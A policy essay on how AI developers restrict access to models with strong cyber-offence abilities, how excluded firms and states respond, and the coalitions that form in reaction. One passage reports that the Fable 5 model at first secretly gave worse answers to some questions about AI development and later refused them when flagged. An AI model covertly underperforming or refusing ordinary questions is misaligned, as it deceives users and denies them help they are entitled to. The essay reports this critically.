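AI developers also treat other actors differently from one another, most directly when they decide who may use a dangerous ability. A developer can publish a model so that anyone may download and alter it. Or it can keep the model on its own servers and check customers' identities, reserve some abilities for organisations it has vetted, or refuse to sell to some customers. It can change these restrictions later, but it cannot recall a published model that thousands of people have copied.

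The main argument for unequal access comes from cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws helps both the programmers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. If both groups get it on the same day, the criminals have an advantage, because an attack needs only one unrepaired flaw while defenders have to update every system. If defenders get it a few months earlier, they can remove many flaws first. The head start lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. Most assessments suggest that China already has one or will have one in slightly less than a year, according to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*.

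### A framework for differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls this strategy "differential access". Its report *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that developers usually ask how criminals might misuse an ability, but not whether important defenders could use it safely. It describes three levels of access:

- **Promote access**, for low-risk abilities. The developer lets everyone use them, and may publish the model or pay defenders to adopt it.
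- **Manage access**, for medium-risk abilities. Vetted users get more than the public does, usually in tiers.
- **Deny by default**, for the most dangerous abilities, such as a tool that would let a small criminal gang attack like a state. Only a few defenders get access, perhaps through a supervised service.

To choose a level, the developer first measures the model's skill on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state's hackers). If the model scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another, it is rated 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in open-source software. It judges possible users by their maturity, meaning how well they protect themselves and whether they have the staff to use the tool, and by their criticality, meaning how much other people would suffer if an attacker got in.

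Makers of operating systems are both critical and highly expert, and are among the first to get access. IAPS gives the same priority to critical organisations with little expertise, such as many energy companies, and puts independent security researchers after them. But it strongly recommends giving advanced abilities only to organisations that meet a minimum standard of security and competence. A water company that badly needs protection may fail that standard. *Asymmetry by Design* therefore relies partly on software suppliers and security firms to pass the benefits on to such organisations.

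### Anthropic's Mythos models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

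In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, from over 15 countries and including power, water and healthcare providers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and for most of them an attack might affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic therefore selected for criticality and maturity, much as IAPS had proposed.

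A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed, so Anthropic was now restricting access to certain abilities instead of the whole model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

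On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even its own foreign employees, and the government's letter did not detail the security concern. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and work with officials on future releases. The department reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

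In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 inside security products. Customers of these products can receive suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic said that from September its public model, Fable 5.1, would also look for flaws but would not develop ways to exploit them.

Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos through three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

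| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

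Individuals must show a government photo ID. Organisations in the upper tiers must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Anthropic moved the existing members of Project Glasswing into the top tier, although it tells other operators of critical infrastructure that most of them don't need that tier. Anthropic may have good reasons to trust its first partners, but the move gives them a lasting advantage over similar organisations that did not join early.

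### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI admitted a wider range of users from the start. It launched its programme in February, two months before Project Glasswing, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity automatically, after which they met fewer refusals when they asked about security. In April OpenAI added higher tiers with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to be more useful and permissive in security work. Large companies such as Bank of America, BlackRock and Cisco took part, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. OpenAI also let the US and British testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, evaluate the model.

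By August the programme, now called Daybreak, had two tiers. The Blue tier gives approved defenders a general model with safeguards adapted to their work. The Red tier adds models trained for cybersecurity, which can test whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. The last factor resembles IAPS's idea of criticality, but OpenAI has wide discretion in applying it.

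Conditions also became stricter for people already in the programme. Since September 1, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or revert to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

### Refusal by ownership

Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, including a growing number in Singapore, as The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* noted. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation controlled by owners in a region it does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. The ban includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based there. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security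 concerns* (2025) put the possible revenue loss in the hundreds of millions.

This rule judges a company by its ownership instead of its conduct. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives several reasons for it, the best being that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. A company's good record is then poor evidence of what it would do under such an order, and its ownership may be better evidence. But a government can also put pressure on a company through its factories and staff, so an American manufacturer with both in China is vulnerable too, even though the rule doesn't restrict it.

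Another reason is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Distillation is something a company does, and an American rival could do it too. Anthropic could look for suspicious patterns of use and close those accounts, though a determined company can spread its requests over many accounts. Anthropic also worries that Chinese companies would use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This reason is mainly commercial and strategic, and it would justify refusing any strong foreign rival, even a careful one.

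The ban also covers much more than dangerous abilities. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore cannot use even a modest Claude model to check its spelling, and no safeguard it adopted would change that. IAPS treats ownership as only one piece of evidence about whether an organisation can be trusted with advanced cyber abilities. Ownership seems a reasonable ground for refusing access to Mythos, because a wrong decision could be disastrous, but a weaker one for refusing access to every model. The best defence of the wider ban is that Anthropic may be unable to tell a games studio from a front for a military laboratory.

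### Who gains from early access

Selective access gives developers a lot of power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the model might find flaws and build products that its competitors could not match. Developers also profit from selective access because it lets them sell a model they consider too dangerous for general release.

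Some of this favouritism is hard to avoid. Amazon's place among Anthropic's first partners looks suspicious because Amazon backs Anthropic financially, but any list of critical companies would probably include it. Amazon runs about 30% of the world's cloud infrastructure, according to *Asymmetry by Design*. Outsiders cannot check the later choices in the same way, because Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

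Small firms and individuals waited longest for Mythos. They could not apply until October, six months after the first partners received it and only two months before the earliest date by which Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models. Small testing firms also have to provide more evidence to qualify for the middle tier. An established firm can qualify with a single credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers and provide a recent report or client reference.

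Giving more organisations direct access makes a leak more likely, which is a reason for caution about how many get it. Suppose each organisation has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. The first 50 may protect billions of people, while the thousandth adds much less protection but about as much risk as any of the others. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need advanced tools, which is far too many for direct access on these assumptions.

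Products that return only results partly solve this problem. A thief who steals a customer's login gets a list of that customer's flaws, which harms the customer but is not a general tool for attacks. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). But a town council would still need somebody to install the repairs. In Lawfare, researchers from IAPS objected that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into better defences where organisations need them most.

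The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that finding and repairing flaws is a more effective strategy than tiering access. The two strategies are compatible, since early access is supposed to speed up repairs. But by June Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing flaws, and each month of early access is worth less if defenders already know of more flaws than they can fix.

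Foreign public bodies have had unequal access. Britain's AISI tested Mythos early, and Anthropic later offered access to the European Union, but Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described the rest of the world as excluded. Press reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* said that the countries that gained participants in June were all friendly to the United States. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some early participants kept the model during the June ban, but that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not, even though Anthropic had invited it.

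A security firm that depends on access to Mythos may also hesitate to criticise Anthropic or support a law that Anthropic opposes. No public evidence shows that this has happened, and Anthropic's stated reasons for removing members concern misuse, not criticism. The published criteria also make it harder to punish a critic quietly. The risk was greater in spring, when there was no formal application process and organisations were lobbying for places.

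### Whether a neutral body could decide

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might be ideal for running large cybersecurity projects like this one. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt instead want the US government to lead a federal programme, because they consider the companies' efforts limited in scope. A government could give access to a hospital or water company that no developer would find profitable to serve.

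But the June ban shows the risk of leaving the decision to one government. Officials cut off allies and Americans' foreign colleagues at the same time, on evidence that Anthropic said it had received only verbally. A US agency is also not neutral between an American power company and a Brazilian one. It already influences who gets into the top tier of Anthropic's programme, because it helps review every application.

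An independent body would have its own problems. It would know less than the developer about what a new model can do, and it might take months to make decisions that matter for only a few months. A developer that could face lawsuits over misuse would also want to keep the power to close an account immediately.

The independent body could publish the criteria, name the admitted organisations when that is safe, and hear appeals, while the developer checks identities, monitors use and suspends accounts in an emergency. At present, an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. Appeals to the independent body would help small firms and make it riskier for a developer to favour organisations it is close to. They would help foreign public bodies much less unless the US government agreed to respect the result.

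## Effects on the actors excluded

A security firm that Anthropic turns away from Mythos can respond in four ways: reform (improving its controls and applying again), defiance (resenting the refusal and behaving worse than before), self-reliance (building or buying a substitute) or counter-organisation (joining other rejected firms to lobby against the rules). Some actors do several at once. A coalition that excludes a company usually hopes for reform, so it needs to know what makes the other three responses more likely.

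### Expulsion in the laboratory

Economists study reform by letting people expel one another from a group. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put 128 students at Brown University into groups of 16 for games of 15 rounds. In each round a student had ten experimental dollars to keep or contribute to a common account. Each dollar contributed paid 20 cents to every member. The group therefore got $3.20 in total, but the contributor got back only 20 cents, so a selfish student would contribute nothing.

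Without expulsion, students contributed 67% of their money in the first round, 31% in the third and 8% in the last. The same students then played a version in which they could vote people out after each round. If at least half the members voted against someone, that person spent the rest of the game in a second group, where everyone received only five dollars a round. Those who remained contributed 83% at first and about 98% by round 12. Other students played the expulsion game twice, and in the second game every remaining member gave everything in rounds 10 to 13.

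The students expelled only one to five of the 16 on average, depending on the version, and everyone they expelled was among the lowest contributors. Most of the improvement came from the threat of expulsion. Students who received some votes but were not expelled tended to give more in the next round.

Most of the expelled students soon contributed nothing, and they had little reason to contribute. A contributed dollar returns exactly one dollar in total to a group of five, so contributing benefits a group only if it has at least six members, and the expelled students' group never grew that large. The good behaviour of the students who stayed depended on the threat of expulsion. Their contributions collapsed in the last round, which had no vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues think the group relied so heavily on fear of expulsion that its members never learned to trust one another.

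This is decent evidence that a club can discipline its members by threatening to expel them, but not that expulsion improves the people expelled, at least when they cannot rejoin.

### When the excluded can return

*Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020) reports an experiment in which excluded players could return. Groups of four played for 20 rounds. Each member could take up to 20 units from a common account of 80, and each unit left there paid 0.4 to everyone. Two votes were enough to exclude a member, who then received 10 units a round while the others averaged about 25. Exclusion lasted one round in some groups and three in others, while the remaining groups voted for a length of one, two or three rounds.

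Relative to the change among members who had stayed, returning members took about five or six units less than in the round that got them excluded. So people do reform when they can come back. When the experimenters fixed the length of exclusion, three rounds reduced taking more than one round did. When the group chose the length, people excluded for longer took more after returning than those excluded for one round. This may be partly because groups gave worse offenders longer exclusions.

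Some returning members took revenge by voting to exclude everyone else in the group.

| Length of exclusion | Share taking revenge, length fixed in advance | Share taking revenge, length chosen by the group |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 43% | 8% |
| Two rounds | Not available | 50% |
| Three rounds | 27% | 46% |

People excluded for one round took revenge far less often when the group could have excluded them for longer than when the length was fixed. Solda and Villeval suggest that the excluded people saw the short exclusion as forgiving. A company may likewise resent a mild response less if campaigners can show that they held back a harsher one. In the fixed-length groups, the apparent difference between one and three rounds of exclusion disappeared once Solda and Villeval allowed for other factors.

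In *Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups*, Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez (2021) formed teams of four in which each member divided ten tokens a round between producing and stealing from the others. Two members were more productive than the other two and so had less to gain from theft. Members who returned after a round of exclusion reduced their theft by roughly one token compared with the rest. But the less productive members also retaliated by voting for more exclusions.

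Baier and colleagues also found that people who had been excluded were more likely to be excluded again, even after controlling for individual and team differences. They attribute this to stigma. A developer that fixes the fault for which campaigners shunned it could likewise be more likely to be shunned again, and if it expects that, it has much less reason to fix the fault.

In most of these experiments, the group controlled nearly everything a member could earn, whereas an AI developer outside a safety coalition keeps its customers, investors and chips. Baier and colleagues describe an experiment by Davis and Johnson in which excluding people only from a chat still deterred free-riding, but a company with millions of customers will probably care less about a missed conversation than a student in a laboratory does. The laboratory results are a better guide to the effects of exclusion from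 a large market.

### Defiance

The criminologist Lawrence Sherman wanted to explain why punishment reduces crime in some cases, increases it in others and often does nothing. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, defined defiance as an increase in offending against the community that punishes, caused by a "proud, shameless reaction" to the punishment. Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, set out the four conditions that must hold together:

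- The offender considers the punishment unfair.
- The offender has weak ties to the community.
- The punishment seems to condemn the person as well as the act.
- The offender denies feeling any shame.

Even an unfair punishment should deter an offender who has strong ties and accepts the shame, but it should have no effect if the offender denies the shame. Sherman applied the theory to groups as well as individuals, so a punishment that looks unfair could make other companies defiant, as well as the one punished.

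Bouffard and Piquero tested the theory on 212 men born in 1945 and raised in Philadelphia who had come into contact with the police at least once. Among men who thought the police had treated them fairly, 52% had further contact. The figure was 61% for men who thought the treatment unfair but had strong ties, 79% for men with weak ties who accepted the shame, and 67% for men with weak ties who denied it.

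The theory predicts that the men who denied the shame would do worst, but there were only 12 of them, so their result means little. Unfair treatment combined with weak ties seems to matter more than denied shame. The measures were also crude. For example, finishing high school was used as a measure of ties to society.

Other studies support the part of the theory about fairness. *The Effect of Sanction Severity and Its Interaction With Procedural Justice* followed 763 adults in Dutch detention and found that harsher sanctions reduced later misconduct only among people who considered their treatment neutral or fair. An Australian experiment compared ordinary prosecution of drink-drivers with conferences meant to repair the harm. *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism* found that the choice between them had no direct effect on reoffending, but that both worked better when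 offenders felt fairly treated and experienced disapproval without rejection. Braithwaite (2018) argues that punishment provokes more defiance than deterrence in most circumstances, which is more than these studies show.

Offenders with money and lawyers are a closer comparison for AI companies. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office began pursuing tens of thousands of people who had invested in tax avoidance schemes. It told them they had broken the law and gave them two weeks to pay bills that reportedly averaged more than A$75,000. Many had bought the schemes on professional advice and were furious at the suggestion that they were tax cheats. Murphy and Harris (2007), in *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, surveyed 652 of them. Those who felt stigmatised were somewhat more likely to report further evasion, but the survey cannot show whether the feeling or the evasion came first. All the factors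 in the statistical model together explained only 7% of the variation in reported evasion.

The investors also organised and set up legal funds, and most refused to pay. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the office's heavy-handed tactics, and the office eventually waived penalties and interest. The office had given the investors a common cause by punishing many people at once, in terms they all found insulting.

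The wording of a demand can by itself affect how people respond. Murphy and Harris describe an experiment in which the tax office sent 2,052 small businesses one of three reminders about an overdue statement. The standard letter stressed penalties, another stressed respect for the taxpayer, and the third explained the office's reasons. The second and third letters both produced more compliance and fewer complaints than the standard one. Random assignment makes the experiment much better evidence of cause than the survey.

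The best evidence on organisations comes from Australian nursing homes. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, sorted inspection teams by their attitude to homes that broke the rules. Compliance rose after visits from teams that expressed strong disapproval but were respectful and forgiving. It fell by about as much after visits from teams that stigmatised offenders. The change after visits from tolerant teams was in between. Disapproval worked better where the home and the inspectors depended on each other, and had no effect where they did not.

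A company's managers and staff can feel ashamed, even though the company itself cannot. PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking particular testing commitments, an act that DeepMind could put right. *The MisAnthropic Statement* condemns a company as a whole, which makes defiance more likely under Sherman's theory. Groups in regular contact with a developer also have a better chance of shaming it into reform than groups it never deals with.

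Defiance, in which punishment makes a company less careful, is easy to confuse with simple refusal. Anthropic's response to being blacklisted by the Pentagon was a refusal, because it went to court and kept two restrictions it had already settled on. There is no good evidence so far that campaigners' criticism has made any AI developer less careful.

### Self-reliance

An excluded actor can also stop needing what it has lost. Suppose that losing foreign chips costs a country 30 a year, and that building its own industry would cost 100. The country will wait if it expects to regain access after two years, because waiting would cost 60, but it will build if it expects to be shut out for five years, because waiting would cost 150. Once it has built the industry, readmission is worth much less to it, so an offer that might have changed its conduct at the start may no longer work. A country that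 still has access but cannot tell whether it will last has a similar reason to build.

The United States began restricting China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them in October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the controls to most of the world and divided countries into three groups. The top group held 18 close allies. The bottom group, which included China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, would get no advanced chips. The middle group of roughly 120 countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, faced national limits of around 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for buyers that met security conditions.

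Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so his prediction was never tested. Excluding a rival can lead a government to restrict many other countries, as this rule did, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

It is harder to say whether the controls sped up China's own chip industry. Before 2022, Chinese technology companies could buy Nvidia's chips and had little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei. The controls gave Huawei customers who had few alternatives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that the controls had failed for this reason. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the mechanism is plausible. That September, Chinese regulators reportedly told large companies to stop buying an Nvidia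 chip that the United States still allowed them to have, which suggests that the government wanted more than renewed access to American chips.

China was already trying to build up its chip industry before the export controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial policy in 2015. The limits on manufacturing equipment also held back production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia was selling. The controls therefore probably increased China's effort to make chips while reducing the number it had to use.

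The claim that American chip limits sped up the development of Chinese models is weaker. Scarce chips give engineers a reason to write efficient software, and DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for getting strong results from limited computing power. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the year before that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. DeepSeek also trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first American limits. Its success is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese developer can do without American technology.

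Hindustan Times reported in July 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had accused some Chinese developers of distilling the two companies' models, which means training new models on their answers. A developer that catches up this way still relies on American models, whatever chips it uses.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is now small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. The leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is longer. These figures don't settle the argument about chip controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them.

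Start-ups can become less dependent on a supplier much more easily than China can. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Design, which some saw as a direct competitor to products from Figma, one of Anthropic's partners. According to Hindustan Times, some founders concluded that Anthropic might take their customers next and turned to cheaper open-weight models, particularly those not built by American frontier developers. Anthropic had not cut these founders off, but they no longer trusted it as a supplier.

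### Counter-coalitions

A counter-coalition is an alliance formed by actors whom another coalition excludes or opposes. Its members will usually say they joined because they were excluded, but they may have had common interests that would have brought them together anyway. Shared interests are the better explanation if actors who were never excluded also join, or if the excluded ones stay after the other coalition admits them.

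#### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations, to promote open development of AI. Shared interests explain most of this alliance. Meta was already publishing its Llama models, and IBM had a large business in open-source software. The Frontier Model Forum had started without them in July 2023, and this exclusion may have affected when the Alliance appeared, as may the regulation then under discussion. Many of the Alliance's other founders, such as Cornell and Yale, were not trying to build frontier models and lost little by being outside the Forum. Meta later joined the Forum without leaving the Alliance.

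#### Leading the Future

Exclusion explains even less about the super PAC network Leading the Future, which appeared in August 2025, weeks after the Senate voted to remove the freeze on state AI laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company helped found the Frontier Model Forum. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's firm had fought California's SB 1047 in 2024 and had helped fund Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that showed how such a campaign could work. These donors had lost a vote and expected more regulation, which was reason enough to organise whether or not anyone had excluded them.

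The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, who has started his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The suggestion that one company is using safety to shut out its rivals can win over businesses that have no strong view on regulation.

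Safety groups responded with a network of their own, Public First, which supports AI regulation. It appeared about three months after Leading the Future, so each side could tell its donors that it was responding to the other.

#### The letter for open models

In July 2026 a group of American companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, published a letter in support of open models. OpenAI signed it within hours, and Google endorsed it shortly afterwards. By the time Hindustan Times reported on the letter, more than 70 Silicon Valley firms had signed, and Anthropic was one of the few notable AI companies that had not.

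Some of the people behind this campaign had lost access to some AI assistance. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it at first made the model give worse answers to some questions about AI development without telling users. Researchers called this anticompetitive. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but the model still refused such questions when Anthropic's systems flagged them. The Trump administration was also considering a trade blacklist that would effectively stop many American businesses from using Chinese open models. At a protest in San Francisco co-hosted by the head of Hugging Face, the AI researcher Mahesh Lambe said that frontier developers were "hoarding intelligence".

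Other signatories had different reasons. Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when more companies do. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, and neither had been shut out of frontier AI. By signing, they gave up little and isolated their main rival. So exclusion, or fear of it, seems to have motivated some researchers and start-ups, while commercial interest better explains why the largest companies signed.

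Amodei replied that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good", so his position is closer to that of many of the signatories than the dispute suggested, though they would still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, defended Anthropic's concern, arguing that users quickly strip the safeguards from any open model. If a coalition said exactly which models it wanted to restrict, developers of the harmless ones would have less reason to join its opponents.

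### The argument that seeking control provokes backlash

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) offers a more general explanation for such opposition. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to give jobs and grants to people who share its worries, and tries to keep some research and models unpublished.

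Outsiders cannot see the motives of people in the AI safety movement, and selfish people would do many of the same things. Outsiders therefore judge the movement by how much power it gains, even when it has good arguments for a policy. Ngo says the results include criticism of billionaire donors, conspiratorial press coverage and the rise of an accelerationist movement centred on open-source AI. He also describes a vicious circle in which people who think they must ensure a good outcome try to control others, meet resistance, become more worried and seek more control.

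Ngo recommends more work on informing the public and on preventing any group from gaining too much power, but he does not conclude that the movement should give up influence. He thinks people can overestimate the harm from bad publicity, and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity would. He would also worry less about whether officials already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, since he expects competent people to become concerned as AI improves.

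The usual reply is that industry would have fought regulation anyway. Companies had money at stake, and many of their leaders disliked regulation long before safety groups had any influence, so the movement at most gave existing opponents a reason to organise. Opponents also choose whatever attack they think will work, so a more modest safety movement would have faced such attacks too. Leading the Future's donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, yet the network attacked Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, for having worked at Palantir.

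A commenter on Ngo's essay raises a different objection, that any issue prominent enough to win laws will become polarised under America's electoral system, however tactfully safety groups behave. The evidence so far is more encouraging. AI had become a major election issue by November 2026, but Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn were still among those leading the push for legislation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that both Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported a declaration of priorities for AI policy.

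The cryptocurrency industry's example supports the reply to Ngo, because the industry built a powerful super PAC to influence its own regulation without an AI safety movement to provoke it. Ngo's argument better explains which attacks work. Sacks could point to the Biden officials Anthropic had hired and to its ties with Open Philanthropy, which made his accusation of regulatory capture more believable. Ngo's argument may also explain why open-source developers and academics, who had little to lose from laws aimed at a few large companies, became suspicious of the people proposing them.

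If both arguments are partly right, a safety coalition cannot avoid opposition from large investors by being more modest, but it may keep smaller groups from joining that opposition. This is a good reason to follow Ngo's advice about legitimacy. Open meetings and published criteria also take little effort, so they are worthwhile even if he is wrong about the cause of the backlash.

### Costs for bystanders

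Disputes over exclusion also affect people who belong to neither side. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for opposing camps had polarised the field. Hickok believes this polarisation is weakening policy just as AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 had similar side effects. A spokeswoman told Hindustan Times that they were meant to keep foreign adversaries from using the model in dangerous ways. But they also applied to American researchers with ordinary questions about AI. Anthropic kept users' data for 30 days, citing trust and safety, and companies that handle sensitive information objected. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it needs records to watch for misuse, but the burden still fell mainly on customers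 who had done nothing wrong.

Opponents of regulation mention small firms more often than any other bystanders. The revenue thresholds in California and New York spare small firms the heaviest legal duties, but they could still be harmed indirectly. Suppose banks agree to buy only certified models, to put pressure on careless frontier developers. Certification is a fixed cost, like an audit, so a start-up that cannot afford it may lose the banks' business even if its model is harmless. The fee would be trivial for the large developers that the banks wanted to influence.

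In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes regulating AI as banking is regulated, with the strictest requirements for the institutions whose failure would do the most damage. Mehta would score each AI system by multiplying the effective computing power used to train it, its autonomy, and its reach (how many people and other systems it could affect). Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A frontier system with a computing score of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 40. A start-up's model with a computing score of 1, the same autonomy and a reach of 0.01 would score 0.008. The required testing and auditing would rise with the score, so small and open-source projects would avoid the heavy requirements.

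The proposal covers systems that developers use internally, and Mehta sees models released to the public as a later stage. Released models would be harder to score because a small team's open model can gain millions of users within weeks, and by then it would be too late to raise its score. Mehta also has no data on what compliance would cost, and the state laws are too new to have produced much. For now, a coalition that wants to spare small firms could ask them what a proposed rule would cost before lawmakers vote on it, and seek exemptions or shared funding for those whose models pose little danger.
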